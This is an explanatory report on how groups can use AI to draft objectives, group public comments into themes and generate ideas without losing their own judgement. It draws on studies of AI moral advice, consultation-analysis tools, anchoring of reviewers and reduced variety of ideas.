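| Operational | The information needed is obtainable | 5 |
| Essential | The set contains only what the decision needs | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
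| Complete | Nothing important is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | People can judge each objective separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives are grouped together | 2 |

The AI scored well on properties that depend mostly on the individual objective, and badly on those that depend on the whole set. Eleven of the 12 sets contained 20 objectives, and many of these were means objectives, even when the prompt had forbidden them. The detailed prompt raised only 15 of 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six.

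Better prompting helped more. In two of the six settings, Simon and Siebert gave the model a list of techniques that help people articulate objectives, such as imagining an ideal option, a critique of its first attempt to use in revising it, or both. They measured the gain with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group of scores tends to be higher. The techniques alone gave 0.17, the critique alone 0.23, and the two together 0.39. With both, the model produced just six objectives, and the score for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5 in one setting and from 2.5 to 5 in the other. Completeness rose by one point in the first setting and fell by half a point in the second. Only someone who already knows what a good set of objectives looks like can write the critique, so part of the gain is due to the expert.

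The raters knew that an AI had written the sets, and they did not score the experts' own objectives on the same scale. INFORMS's press release for the study, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), quotes the researchers as saying that AI "cannot yet distinguish what truly matters", which is too broad a claim. The release lists several leading models, but every scored set came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model that today's best models far surpass. Simon and Siebert found broadly similar results when they tried some of the prompts on other models of the time. Current models are probably much better at following an instruction to leave out means objectives.

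They may not do as well at completeness. GPT-4o Mini came close to a complete set of objectives in only one setting, energy decisions in the US Department of Defense. The published objectives for that setting came from public documents, which Simon and Siebert think the AI had probably seen. This is only one case, but it suggests that AI can list what an organisation wants when the organisation has already written it down. The hospital's patients have not written down how they would trade a shorter wait against a clinic closer to home.

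There is also a good argument for letting AI inform this judgement, because people often fail to think of objectives that they would recognise as their own. Ralph Keeney, who developed this way of working with objectives, reviewed two of the AI's lists and called them "better than most individuals could create", though unfit for evaluating options as they stood. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm first, so that the AI's list does not anchor them, and then merge the two lists by hand.

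### AI advice on moral questions

The experiments so far give little evidence that people hold their values more firmly than their estimates. Showing people an AI's view of what is fair may therefore be no safer than showing them its estimates.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, most of which asked whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group answered in a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard a supposed AI give its answer, one with a sentence or two of reasons and the other without. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

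People who heard the AI's reasons agreed with it 0.8 standard deviations more than people who heard only its answers, and about as much as people agreed with the actors. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same people wrote on a private form. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% did, so those people seem to have changed their minds rather than just gone along politely. A secret ballot would protect a workshop from polite conformity but not from persuasion by an AI.

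The groups had only about 41 people each, and the "AI" was a hidden operator playing recordings in a synthetic voice. The researchers do not report a direct test of the bare answer against the control group. Their conclusion that it had little effect rests on comparison with the other groups and on interviews, in which some participants dismissed the machine as undertrained. The main measure is also hard to interpret. The researchers say they derived the baseline from the control group, but they treat closeness to it as conformity, which makes sense only if the baseline was the scripted answers.

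A much larger experiment found that giving reasons for the advice made no difference to its influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people in the United States whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When ChatGPT's advice included an argument, 70% of those advised to push approved of pushing, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma.

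The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The American participants read one piece of written advice, while the Russian participants heard a robotic voice give one objectionable answer after another, which may have taught them to ignore it unless it gave reasons. Either way, the hospital cannot protect its group by showing only the AI's answer without its reasons. It would be safer to have people record their own view of what is fair before they see the AI's answer.

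The influence can also outlast the conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. People moved towards their chatbot's principle, and most of the shift remained when they answered alone two weeks later. In a second experiment with 274 people, the stronger leaning towards rules was associated with less support for new public policies that the chatbot had not been set up to discuss. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no such indirect effect on policy support.

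In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report similar two-week shifts among 53 people, who found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The persuading chatbot generally pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but the researchers say further checks ruled this out as the explanation.

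The chatbots in both studies were instructed to persuade, and an ordinary assistant is not. But a workshop member who spends an evening asking an assistant whether overbooking is fair might well come to the workshop believing that a view the assistant influenced is entirely their own.

### Setting weights before anyone sees a ranking

Suppose two proposals are competing for the last of the five places. Proposal A, overbooking, scores 9 out of 10 for savings and 3 for fairness. Proposal B, the volunteer driver scheme, scores 4 for savings and 9 for fairness. The group ranks them by multiplying each score by the weight of its objective and adding the results.

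| Weight on savings | Weight on fairness | Proposal A | Proposal B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | B |

If the weight on savings is *w* and the weight on fairness is 1 − *w*, A's total is 3 + 6*w* and B's is 9 − 5*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 6/11, or about 0.545, and A has the higher total only when *w* is above that.

The group should set its weights before anyone sees an AI ranking. Few people have a view of fairness precise enough to choose between weights of 0.5 and 0.6. If the group discusses the weights after seeing A at the top of the ranking, somebody who likes A can propose 0.6 and sound reasonable, perhaps without realising that the ranking influenced their choice.

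It first has to agree what the scales mean. A weight of 0.6 on savings is a different judgement if a score of 10 means saving £50,000 a year than if it means saving £500,000. A sensible order is to fix the two ends of each scale, then the weights, then the scores, and then calculate the ranking.

Redundant objectives can undo this care. Say an AI has suggested three objectives, "savings", "filled slots" and "fairness", and the group weights them equally because that seems neutral. Filled slots matter to this group mainly because they save money, so suppose that both proposals score the same on filled slots as on savings. A now wins by 7.0 to 5.7. Savings have in effect received two-thirds of the weight, although nobody argued for that.

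The group may not need exact weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which concerns AI systems that grade other systems' answers, infers a range of acceptable weights from each person's choices between pairs of options. A workshop could borrow this method, which produced a consistent range for 78 of 80 evaluators with at most four choices per person. For example, a nurse might prefer an imaginary proposal that scores 4 for savings and 8 for fairness to one that scores 8 for savings and 4 for fairness. That choice puts the nurse's weight on savings below 0.5, and B beats A at every weight in that range. If the 12 members' ranges fall on both sides of 0.545, no calculation will settle the choice between A and B, and the members have to discuss what they are willing to trade.

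Some researchers have asked AI to supply the weights as well. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play stakeholders and rate the importance of criteria for scheduling outpatient appointments. The researchers also inferred weights from the agents' choices between ways of setting up an emergency department. In most cases, accounting for uncertainty in the weights led to a different schedule or set-up than using the average weights. They conclude that such weights need an audit before use. An audit can show that an agent's weights are unstable, but the hospital's patients may disagree even with stable ones. The hospital could rehearse the exercise with simulated stakeholders and then ask the real ones.

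### Facts and values do not separate cleanly

A group usually can't separate the facts from its values, though all this may seem to assume that it can. Someone who gives overbooking a 3 for fairness has already decided which patients to compare and whether an hour in a waiting room is a serious harm. Even the savings score depends on whose costs count, since a driver scheme that is expensive for the hospital may save patients a day's pay.

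Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a case very close to the invented one. Some clinics use machine learning to predict which patients are likely to miss an appointment, and put those patients into overbooked slots or just after them. The scheduling system minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's overtime and idle time. At one large specialty clinic, Black patients were more likely to miss appointments, and the researchers showed that such a system would make them wait about 30% longer than other patients. When they set the system to minimise waiting for whichever racial group would wait longest, the gap disappeared and the weighted sum stayed similar.

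The gap would have existed even if the predictions had been perfectly accurate, because it came from the decision to add up everyone's waiting time without asking who was waiting. That decision is a value judgement, but it looks like a technical detail, so a group that left "the technical part" to AI would not have discussed it.

The objection is correct, but it is a reason to draw up the list more carefully. A row can mix fact and value, as long as somebody asks what choices went into a number and who made them, and asks the same about the hidden choices in a set of themes. Where fact and value can't be separated, as in a fairness score, "may inform" is usually the right mark. The AI can estimate how long different patients would wait, and people can then decide what fairness score those waits deserve.

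People also discover what they value by looking at real options. The group may set the weight on savings at 0.6, then hear in detail how overbooking would work and realise that fairness matters more to them than they had thought. Holding them to a number they no longer believe in would be silly. They could change it if they record the old weight, apply the new one to all 40 proposals, and give a reason that does not mention which proposal wins. "Overbooking would mostly hit patients who take two buses to get here" would be acceptable, but "otherwise we lose the drivers" would not. Someone determined to save the driver scheme could give the first reason while thinking the second, but the board could see from the record that the weight had changed after the ranking came out, and ask why.

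## Checking how AI has grouped comments and ideas

The hospital's list of reserved judgements doesn't include sorting the 600 comments, probably because sorting looks like clerical work. But whoever sorts the comments decides which complaints count as the same, and most of the workshop will see only the resulting nine headings on a wall, with a number beside each. To check the grouping, people need to know where in the process those decisions happen.

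### Grouping comments by distance

One way to find themes in comments is to cluster them numerically. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2025), a study of what people experience under flickering light, used a typical sequence of steps. Software split people's accounts into sentences, and a language model turned each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. A second program shortened the lists, because grouping works poorly on very long ones. A clustering program called HDBSCAN then made a cluster from each region where many sentences lay close together. The software picked out the 10 to 15 words most typical of each cluster, and an LLM wrote a label from those words and a few short excerpts.

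The LLM that writes the labels is therefore never given most of the text. Suppose 60 of the hospital's comments form a cluster about the telephone. In the typical ones, people complain that nobody picked up, so the LLM labels the cluster "unanswered calls". A few of the 60 come from deaf patients who cannot use the telephone, and people who read only the label won't learn about that problem.

The number of clusters also depends on settings that somebody has to choose. With K-means, another common method, the analyst usually sets the number of groups first, and the program then places them so that texts lie as close as possible to their group's centre. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) calls finding the best number a well-known challenge. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) describes trying various minimum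 cluster sizes and four thresholds for merging similar clusters, which led to 14 themes for posts on X and 22 for posts on Bluesky. Statistical scores of how compact and separate the clusters are can help with this choice, but they cannot show whether 14 themes are more useful than 30 to the people who will act on them.

HDBSCAN leaves texts that lie in no dense region ungrouped and marks them as outliers, which an analyst may then drop as noise. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the weaknesses of language models, reports that many of the papers set aside in this way were close to an existing cluster. A group of similar comments can also be missed because it is smaller than the minimum cluster size. If that minimum is 12, the hospital's 11 comments from patients who could not read their letters cannot become a theme, however alike they are.

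The choice of method can matter as much as the settings. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes early tests of four ways to group points that an LLM had extracted from consultation responses. K-means recovered 81% of the themes that people had found. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the nearest texts until it reaches a cut-off, recovered 58%.

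### Grouping comments with an LLM

An LLM can also read the comments and propose themes directly. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a tool of this kind for civil servants who analyse public consultations. The developers first tried a popular clustering package, but users found its topics hard to understand and could not easily bring in their own. It also struggled with responses that belonged to several topics. Consult instead runs a chain of LLM prompts:

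1. Add background to the consultation question.
2. Classify each response as for or against the proposal.
3. Read the responses in batches and list the themes in each batch.
4. Merge the lists, combining themes that resemble each other.
5. Reword the themes so that they do not take sides.
6. Mark which themes each response contains, and give a reason.

No setting in this chain fixes the number of themes, but the merging prompt has much the same effect. A view that appeared in only one batch can easily be merged into a broader theme. Neutral wording can also hide opposing views. "Stop sending reminders" and "send more reminders" may both end up under "reminders", and the count for that theme does not show how many people wanted each.

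The Department for Transport developed its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute. CAT makes several passes over the responses in different random orders before merging the themes, and it maps a theme to a response only if most of its LLM runs agree. It also keeps a separate list of "golden insights", rare themes that may matter for policy. This is a sensible way to protect rare views, but the model makes the first selection, so reviewers have to judge whether it picked the right ones.

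Different models can produce very different themes from the same comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs 1,260 public comments on a US rule about the food that shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four were at least 92% accurate at telling support from opposition. However, the average number of themes ranged from 137 to 237 across the models, and all four placed a comment under the same theme only 1.4% of the time. With a list of 17 categories written by experts, the figure rose to 30%.

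The 1.4% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the models could word their themes freely, no step merged similar themes, and the researchers had to choose how similar two labels must be to count as the same. But changing the model altered the themes more than rewording the prompt did, so a different model might well have given the hospital a different set of nine themes. Using a fixed list of themes is not a complete solution either. Najera and colleagues argue that it suppresses disagreement about what a comment means without settling it.

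AI does not consistently group comments too broadly or too finely. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the LLM produced fewer and much larger themes than human analysts. But in some old Department for Transport consultations, people had used themes as general as "Benefits (general)", and the CAT drew out specific benefits. The right level of detail depends on what the group can do about each theme. "Transport" is too broad for the hospital if bus timetables and parking charges need different proposals.

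### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluators need a measure of how closely two people, or a person and an AI, agree on themes. Suppose a patient writes that nobody answered the clinic's phone, the bus had stopped running and the letter was in English. The AI marks "phone" and "transport". A nurse marks both of these and "language".

Precision is the share of the AI's marks that the nurse also made, which is 2 out of 2. Recall is the share of the nurse's marks that the AI also made, which is 2 out of 3. F1 combines them:

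F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.667 ÷ 1.667 = 0.8

F1 is 1 if the marks are identical and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is low. For theme mapping, evaluators usually calculate it for each comment and take the average. In this example F1 is fairly high, at 0.8, even though the AI missed the only theme that the workshop would not have thought of by itself.

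Plain percentage agreement overstates a program's performance even more, because it also counts as agreement every theme that both the program and the people left unmarked. If there are 15 possible themes and each comment contains one, a program that never marks anything will agree with people 93% of the time.

### Blind and visible checks of the CAT

In the Department for Transport's blind tests of the CAT, people and the tool worked separately on about 9,100 responses to 11 questions. People found 165 themes, and the CAT found 124 of them (75%), with the share ranging from 57% to 85% depending on the question. The CAT then received the human themes and mapped them to the responses with an average F1 of 0.75. It found most of the themes that people had marked in the responses, with a recall of 0.90, but it also assigned many that people had not.

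Only half of the themes the CAT generated matched a human theme. The rest could be themes that people missed, themes they thought too minor to list, or themes the CAT made up. The evaluation does not distinguish between these, and it relied on another LLM, which can make mistakes, to decide which themes matched.

In the live tests, civil servants saw the CAT's themes for 32 questions, read a random sample of the responses, and changed any themes they disagreed with. The CAT's lists had already included 90% of the main themes on their final lists. Social researchers also corrected the themes it had assigned to 720 responses across seven questions, and the original assignments had an F1 score of 0.93 against the corrected ones.

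Anchoring would explain the rise from 75% to 90% and from 0.75 to 0.93, because a reviewer who sees a plausible theme tends to keep it. The Department for Transport acknowledges this risk. But the comparison cannot prove that anchoring caused the rise, because the live tests used different questions and some used newer models. The live reviewers also knew the policy, whereas crowdworkers had done much of the blind labelling. The closest comparison is within a single call for ideas on transport strategy. The CAT found an average of 75% of the human themes on three questions in the blind test, and 84% on 19 questions in the live one.

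The scoring also favours the live figures. A theme that the CAT missed counts against it in a blind test if people found the theme independently, but in a live test only if a reviewer notices that it is missing. The evaluation suggests that human review brings the chance of finding every main theme close to 100%. The live results cannot show this, because they treat the reviewers' final list as complete and so do not count themes that both the CAT and the reviewers missed.

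### An experiment on the same texts

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides more direct evidence that suggested themes change people's judgements. Online workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19, using 20 fixed themes. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggestions and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

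GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against people who saw no suggestions, but 0.79 when the same output was measured against people who saw its suggestions as text. The texts and themes were also identical, so the datasets cannot explain the difference this time. A second model, Llama, had almost the same rise, from 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the labels. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for deciding about vaccination when people labelled without suggestions, with 4 excerpts out of 200, but it tied for second place with 19 when they saw suggestions. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how useful they found them.

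The suggestions did not necessarily make the labels worse. Unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, and Schroeder and colleagues think the suggestions may have taught some of them how to do the task. The workers were also not experts and had no connection with the communities in the conversations. A booking clerk would probably be better at resisting a bad label. Still, the experiment makes it likely that anchoring contributed to the CAT's improvement, and it means that a high score from reviewers who saw the AI's answer first is weak evidence that the answer was right.

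### The model's confidence did not reveal its errors

Reviewers would have much less to read if the AI could flag doubtful decisions, but the LLM's probabilities did not identify them in the Department for Transport's tests of the CAT. An LLM calculates a probability for each token it might produce next, including the "True" or "False" it gives when asked whether a comment contains a theme. The Department expected lower probabilities where the CAT disagreed with people, but the model gave its answer a probability close to 1 in every mapping decision tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong. The probability measures how likely the model is to produce that word after that prompt, not whether the theme is present.

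The CAT now shows a range around each theme's frequency, such as 12% to 16%, which it calculates by repeatedly drawing new samples from the responses it has already labelled. The range shows how much the frequency might change with a different but similar set of responses. It does not account for labelling errors, so a theme that the AI consistently mislabels can have a narrow but misleading range.

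Disagreement between models may be a better signal of error. Najera and colleagues propose running several models and having people check the comments on which the models disagree. This seems promising, but they have not shown that it finds more errors than checking the same number of randomly chosen comments, and it will miss errors that all the models share.

### Consult in Scotland

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided the responses among themselves, checked the themes Consult had assigned, and corrected them where needed. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 was 0.76. The median check took 23 seconds. At that rate, checking the hospital's 600 comments would take nearly four hours. It would probably take longer, because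 a few long comments take far more time than the median.

Consult's 0.76 is about the same as the CAT's blind score, even though the Scottish reviewers could see the AI's answers. They still made more than 2,400 changes. This is another reason not to attribute the whole gap in the CAT's results to anchoring.

Most of the changes hardly affected the order of the themes, which moved by about one place or less on average. Responses that fitted none of the themes were a more serious problem. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, adding it to 14% of responses, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", which means Consult had treated some people who gave an unlisted reason as if they had given none.

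Some of these cases were reviewers' mistakes, and in others the reviewers were only recording a negative opinion. The reviewers later found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing themes before Consult and the reviewers shortened it. They concluded that they should have trusted the AI's first list more and changed it less. Gaps in a final list are therefore not always the AI's fault, and the long list is worth keeping.

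### Comparing people with people

An F1 of 0.76 is hard to interpret unless we know how well people agree with each other. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a later, much larger trial on a consultation about disability benefits and employment support. Pairs of reviewers gave identical themes to 65% of 17,000 responses, with an F1 of 0.710. In a second phase, single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of about 71,000 responses, with an F1 of 0.816. The evaluators concluded that Consult's themes matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' themes matched each other.

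That is true, but it is weak evidence of Consult's quality because all the reviewers started from Consult's answer. Two people who edit the same draft will usually differ more from each other than from the draft, since each makes some changes that the other does not. If two reviewers each left a random 73% of responses unchanged, both would leave only 53% unchanged, and the rest would match only where they made the same correction. Consult could therefore do better in this comparison even if its themes were mediocre.

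Agreement was lower on responses from an organised campaign. Reviewers agreed with each other at an F1 of about 0.48, and with Consult at 0.46 and 0.42. In the second phase, Consult's score on the same three campaign questions rose to about 0.86. The evaluators found this encouraging but did not explain it, and such a large rise makes it hard to know which figure to believe.

A smaller, earlier test is more useful here. According to DSIT, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. The advisers matched the senior adviser on 70% to 73% of the themes. The AI matched the senior adviser on 62%, and the two advisers matched each other at the same rate. That version of Consult used GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better. But two people who knew the subject agreed less than two-thirds of the time, which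 limits what any score against a single person can show.

### Minority views in summaries

The tests of the CAT and Consult mostly measure common themes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) looked at less common opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 LLMs summarise them. To score the summaries from 0 to 1, they trained a small model on ratings from 3,600 people who had each written an opinion and then judged how well a summary represented it.

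For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented people who said their view differed less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07. When the researchers used embeddings to pick out unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. There was almost no gap between randomly formed groups of the same sizes.

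These gaps are small but consistent. They depend on a scoring model whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), and the study compared the LLMs with one another rather than with human writers. A person writing a short summary of 1,000 opinions would probably leave out rare views too.

There was almost no overlap between the people who felt alone in their view and the people who said something unusual. Those who felt alone often said fairly ordinary things, sometimes hesitantly, while those who said unusual things often did not realise it. A program that searches for outliers may therefore find the patient who missed an appointment because of a religious festival, but not the one who writes "maybe it's just me, but the letter made no sense".

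The Department for Transport also checked whether the CAT mapped themes less accurately for particular groups and found no systematic difference, including for people whose main language was not English. However, everyone in that test belonged to an online research panel and presumably wrote English fairly well. The test also covered only mapping, so the hospital cannot use it to show that a theme about language would have made the list.

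### How many comments to read

Reading a random sample lets people see what the comments contain without relying on the AI. If 5% of comments contain a theme, the chance that *n* randomly chosen comments all lack it is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. Reading 59 comments therefore gives a 95% chance of seeing the theme at least once.

Seeing every theme takes more reading. If 15 themes each appear in 5% of comments, independently of one another, the chance of seeing them all in *n* comments is (1 − 0.95ⁿ)¹⁵, which reaches 95% when *n* is 111. If the themes are not independent, 112 comments are enough even in the worst case.

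The Department for Transport used 200,000 simulated consultations to build a calculator for the same question. For a consultation with 15 themes and 5,000 responses, the recommended starting sample is 120 responses. Reviewers then continue if they are still finding themes that the CAT missed.

For a view found in 1% of comments, the number is 299. The hospital can read somewhat fewer because it has only 600 comments, and each one it reads leaves fewer unread comments that could contain the view.

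| For a 95% chance of seeing | From a very large set | From 600 comments |
|---|---|---|
| One theme found in 5% of comments | 59 | 56 |
| All of 15 such themes | 111 | 101 |
| One view found in 1% of comments | 299 | 235 |

The eleven comments about unreadable letters make up just under 2% of the 600. Someone who reads a sample of 111 comments has a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them but only a 63% chance of seeing at least two, and a single comment may not look like a theme. A sample of this size works well for checking the main themes but is unreliable for finding rare views.

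The sample has to be random because the first 111 comments to arrive may all come from one clinic that sent its request early. If staff wrote most of the comments, a single sample would contain few from patients, so it is better to sample the two groups separately.

### From a blind sample to a final list

The facilitator and a booking clerk can begin with a blind review, in which each reads the same 111 comments without seeing the AI's themes and lists their own. In the live tests of the CAT, reviewing 100 responses took an average of 160 minutes, so this might take each of them about three hours. They should keep the lists, because after seeing the AI's themes they will not be able to reconstruct what they would have thought without them.

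Next they compare the lists. They may have overlooked a theme that only the AI found, so they look at the comments behind it before rejecting it. If only they found a theme, they search the other 489 comments for it. The comparison can also produce ideas that were on neither list. In the study by Najera and colleagues, an annotator labelled 40 comments before seeing the labels from four LLMs, then revised 21 labels. Nine of the revisions introduced an idea that was absent from the models' first round. This was one person, and nobody tested whether the new labels were better, but the result suggests that people can learn from an AI's themes without simply adopting them, at least if they have already formed their own.

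They then split and merge themes. A useful test is whether the comments under one heading could all have the same remedy. In the Scottish trial, reviewers split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each, because they needed to know which groups people were worried about. Makinson and colleagues report that revising themes got no easier with each round, and that reviewers worried about getting the themes perfect because they could not change them later. The hospital should keep its list of themes open to change and rerun the mapping whenever it changes one.

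Each theme also needs quotations that people can trace to the original comments. The Scottish reviewers began with three examples per theme and asked for more, and the developers gave them ten. Some of the quotations should be picked at random from the theme, because the examples the AI chooses will tend to be the ones that fit best. The reader checks that the quoted words appear in the comment and support the label. Reviewers of the CAT found cases where it had inferred more than the comment supported, and others where it had misidentified the writer's attitude.

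People can check the 40 proposals more simply by reading them all, as the Department for Transport required for consultations with fewer than 50 responses. The main danger is that the AI merges proposals that people need to choose between. If it combines volunteer drivers and taxi vouchers into "help with transport", the workshop will score them as one proposal, even though their costs are very different.

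The last step is to search for dissent, because, as Will Allen warns, the first synthesis can easily frame the discussion. Under each heading, someone looks for comments that contradict it, such as one from a patient under "patients forget" who remembered. Someone also reads every comment that the AI marked as "other" or as giving no reason, because the Scottish reviewers found many of the reasons that Consult had missed there. A second model, or the same one with a different prompt, can list comments whose reasons fit none of the nine themes. At the hospital, someone looks through "letters" and "staff" as well as "other", because the AI has split the eleven comments about language among all three.

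## Using AI to generate ideas and problem maps without letting it set the direction

Someone who doubts a theme can reread the comments. An AI-generated proposal or map often has no such source to check, so the group needs its own earlier work to compare it with.

A problem-solving group needs at least five things that an AI could draft first.

| What the AI drafts | At the hospital | What the group may lose |
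|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | "Patients forget their appointments" | The disagreement about what the problem is |
| Ideas | Twenty proposals for reducing missed appointments | Proposals that only one person in the room would have thought of |
| Scenarios | Three accounts of the clinics in five years' time | Events that only local people would expect, such as another bus route closing |
| Causal map | Boxes and arrows explaining why patients stay away | Causes that nobody has written down, and doubts about the arrows |
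| Draft strategy | Two pages on how to carry out the chosen proposals | The reasons, which people often work out as they write |

These losses are what anchoring would lead one to expect, but most of the experiments concern ideas.

### Better solutions at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science*, describes a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024 each of them spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as a new product or new packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair combined one person from research and development with one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the solutions without knowing who had used AI.

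| Condition | Gain in quality over one person without AI | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 6.3% | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 9.6% | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 10.2% | 0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. A workshop is more like the pairs, though, and the gain from giving a pair AI was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long, but length did not predict scores among people without AI, and the short ideas people wrote at the start of the day were also better with AI. This suggests that the experts were not just rewarding polish.

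AI also changed what people proposed. Among those working alone without it, R&D staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce mostly technical or mostly commercial solutions, perhaps because one partner dominated, while pairs with AI produced more that fell in between. That is probably good for a single proposal but less clearly good for a list of 40, because the hospital invites both clerks and doctors in the hope that they will suggest different things.

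The solutions written with AI were also more similar to one another in meaning. The gap in quality between people's best and worst ideas stayed the same, but this doesn't show that the ideas stayed as varied, since ten proposals for text reminders can range from excellent to useless.

Each person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Choosing at random would give 20%. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because the whole set was better. The researchers did not test why people with AI chose their best idea less often, but they suggest that the AI's habit of agreeing may have made people less critical, or that people understand an idea less well when they did not fully work it out themselves.

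### Advertisements made with an AI partner

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports a larger experiment on a simpler task. In it, 2,234 people in the United States had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures.

In an experiment by Ju and Aral, people with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people with a human partner. Raters scored the text of the ads made with AI 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the pictures 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, those made with AI and those made by two people performed about equally well overall. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the AI added to what one person would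 have done.

The ads made with AI were less varied. Ju and Aral measured how far each ad's text was from the average text in its condition, and ads made with an AI partner were closer to it. This is unsurprising because the same model, with the same general instructions, wrote more than half of the text in a typical human-AI team. People who left more of the writing to the AI also produced more typical ads.

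Teams whose messages kept to the task did not show this loss of variety. But Ju and Aral did not assign people a communication style or tell them how much to delegate, so these patterns may reflect differences between the people. Ju and Aral suggest that managers who value variety first hold brainstorming sessions without AI. This is sensible advice, but their experiment did not test it.

### Ideas that resemble one another

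Researchers have found the same pattern in other creative tasks. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas made writers' individual stories more creative but more similar to one another.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of a task in which people had to invent a toy. Only 6% of the ideas people had with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas they had without it. These percentages depend on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) notes that the original tasks came from everyday life and were designed to measure individual creativity, so the gap may be smaller when people work on a problem at their own organisation.

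Variety makes it more likely that at least one of the hospital's five funded proposals will work. Suppose each has a 30% chance of working. If they are different enough to succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they are all versions of the same idea and succeed or fail together, it is 70%. Higher average quality could make up for some loss of variety, but it would take a large improvement to make up for this much.

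AI may also reduce the number of ideas that people contribute. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), 24 people brainstormed in groups of three with and without AI, and also individually with AI. People in groups contributed fewer ideas of their own when they used AI, and the quality did not change significantly. With only eight groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in quality. Groups with AI did better than individuals with AI on originality, elaboration and flexibility, which is a reason to keep group workshops rather than have people work alone with AI.

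Using several chatbots probably won't restore the lost variety. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that spreading users across AI providers did not do so. If three people at the hospital each consult a different chatbot the night before and arrive with the same proposal, the others may mistake this for independent agreement.

### Asking the AI for questions

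Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, provide the best evidence on how to keep ideas varied. They asked 486 people for new uses for car sensors and randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of four versions of an LLM. One version rewrote people's ideas, one made suggestions, one asked questions, and one behaved normally. Car industry experts judged the ideas.

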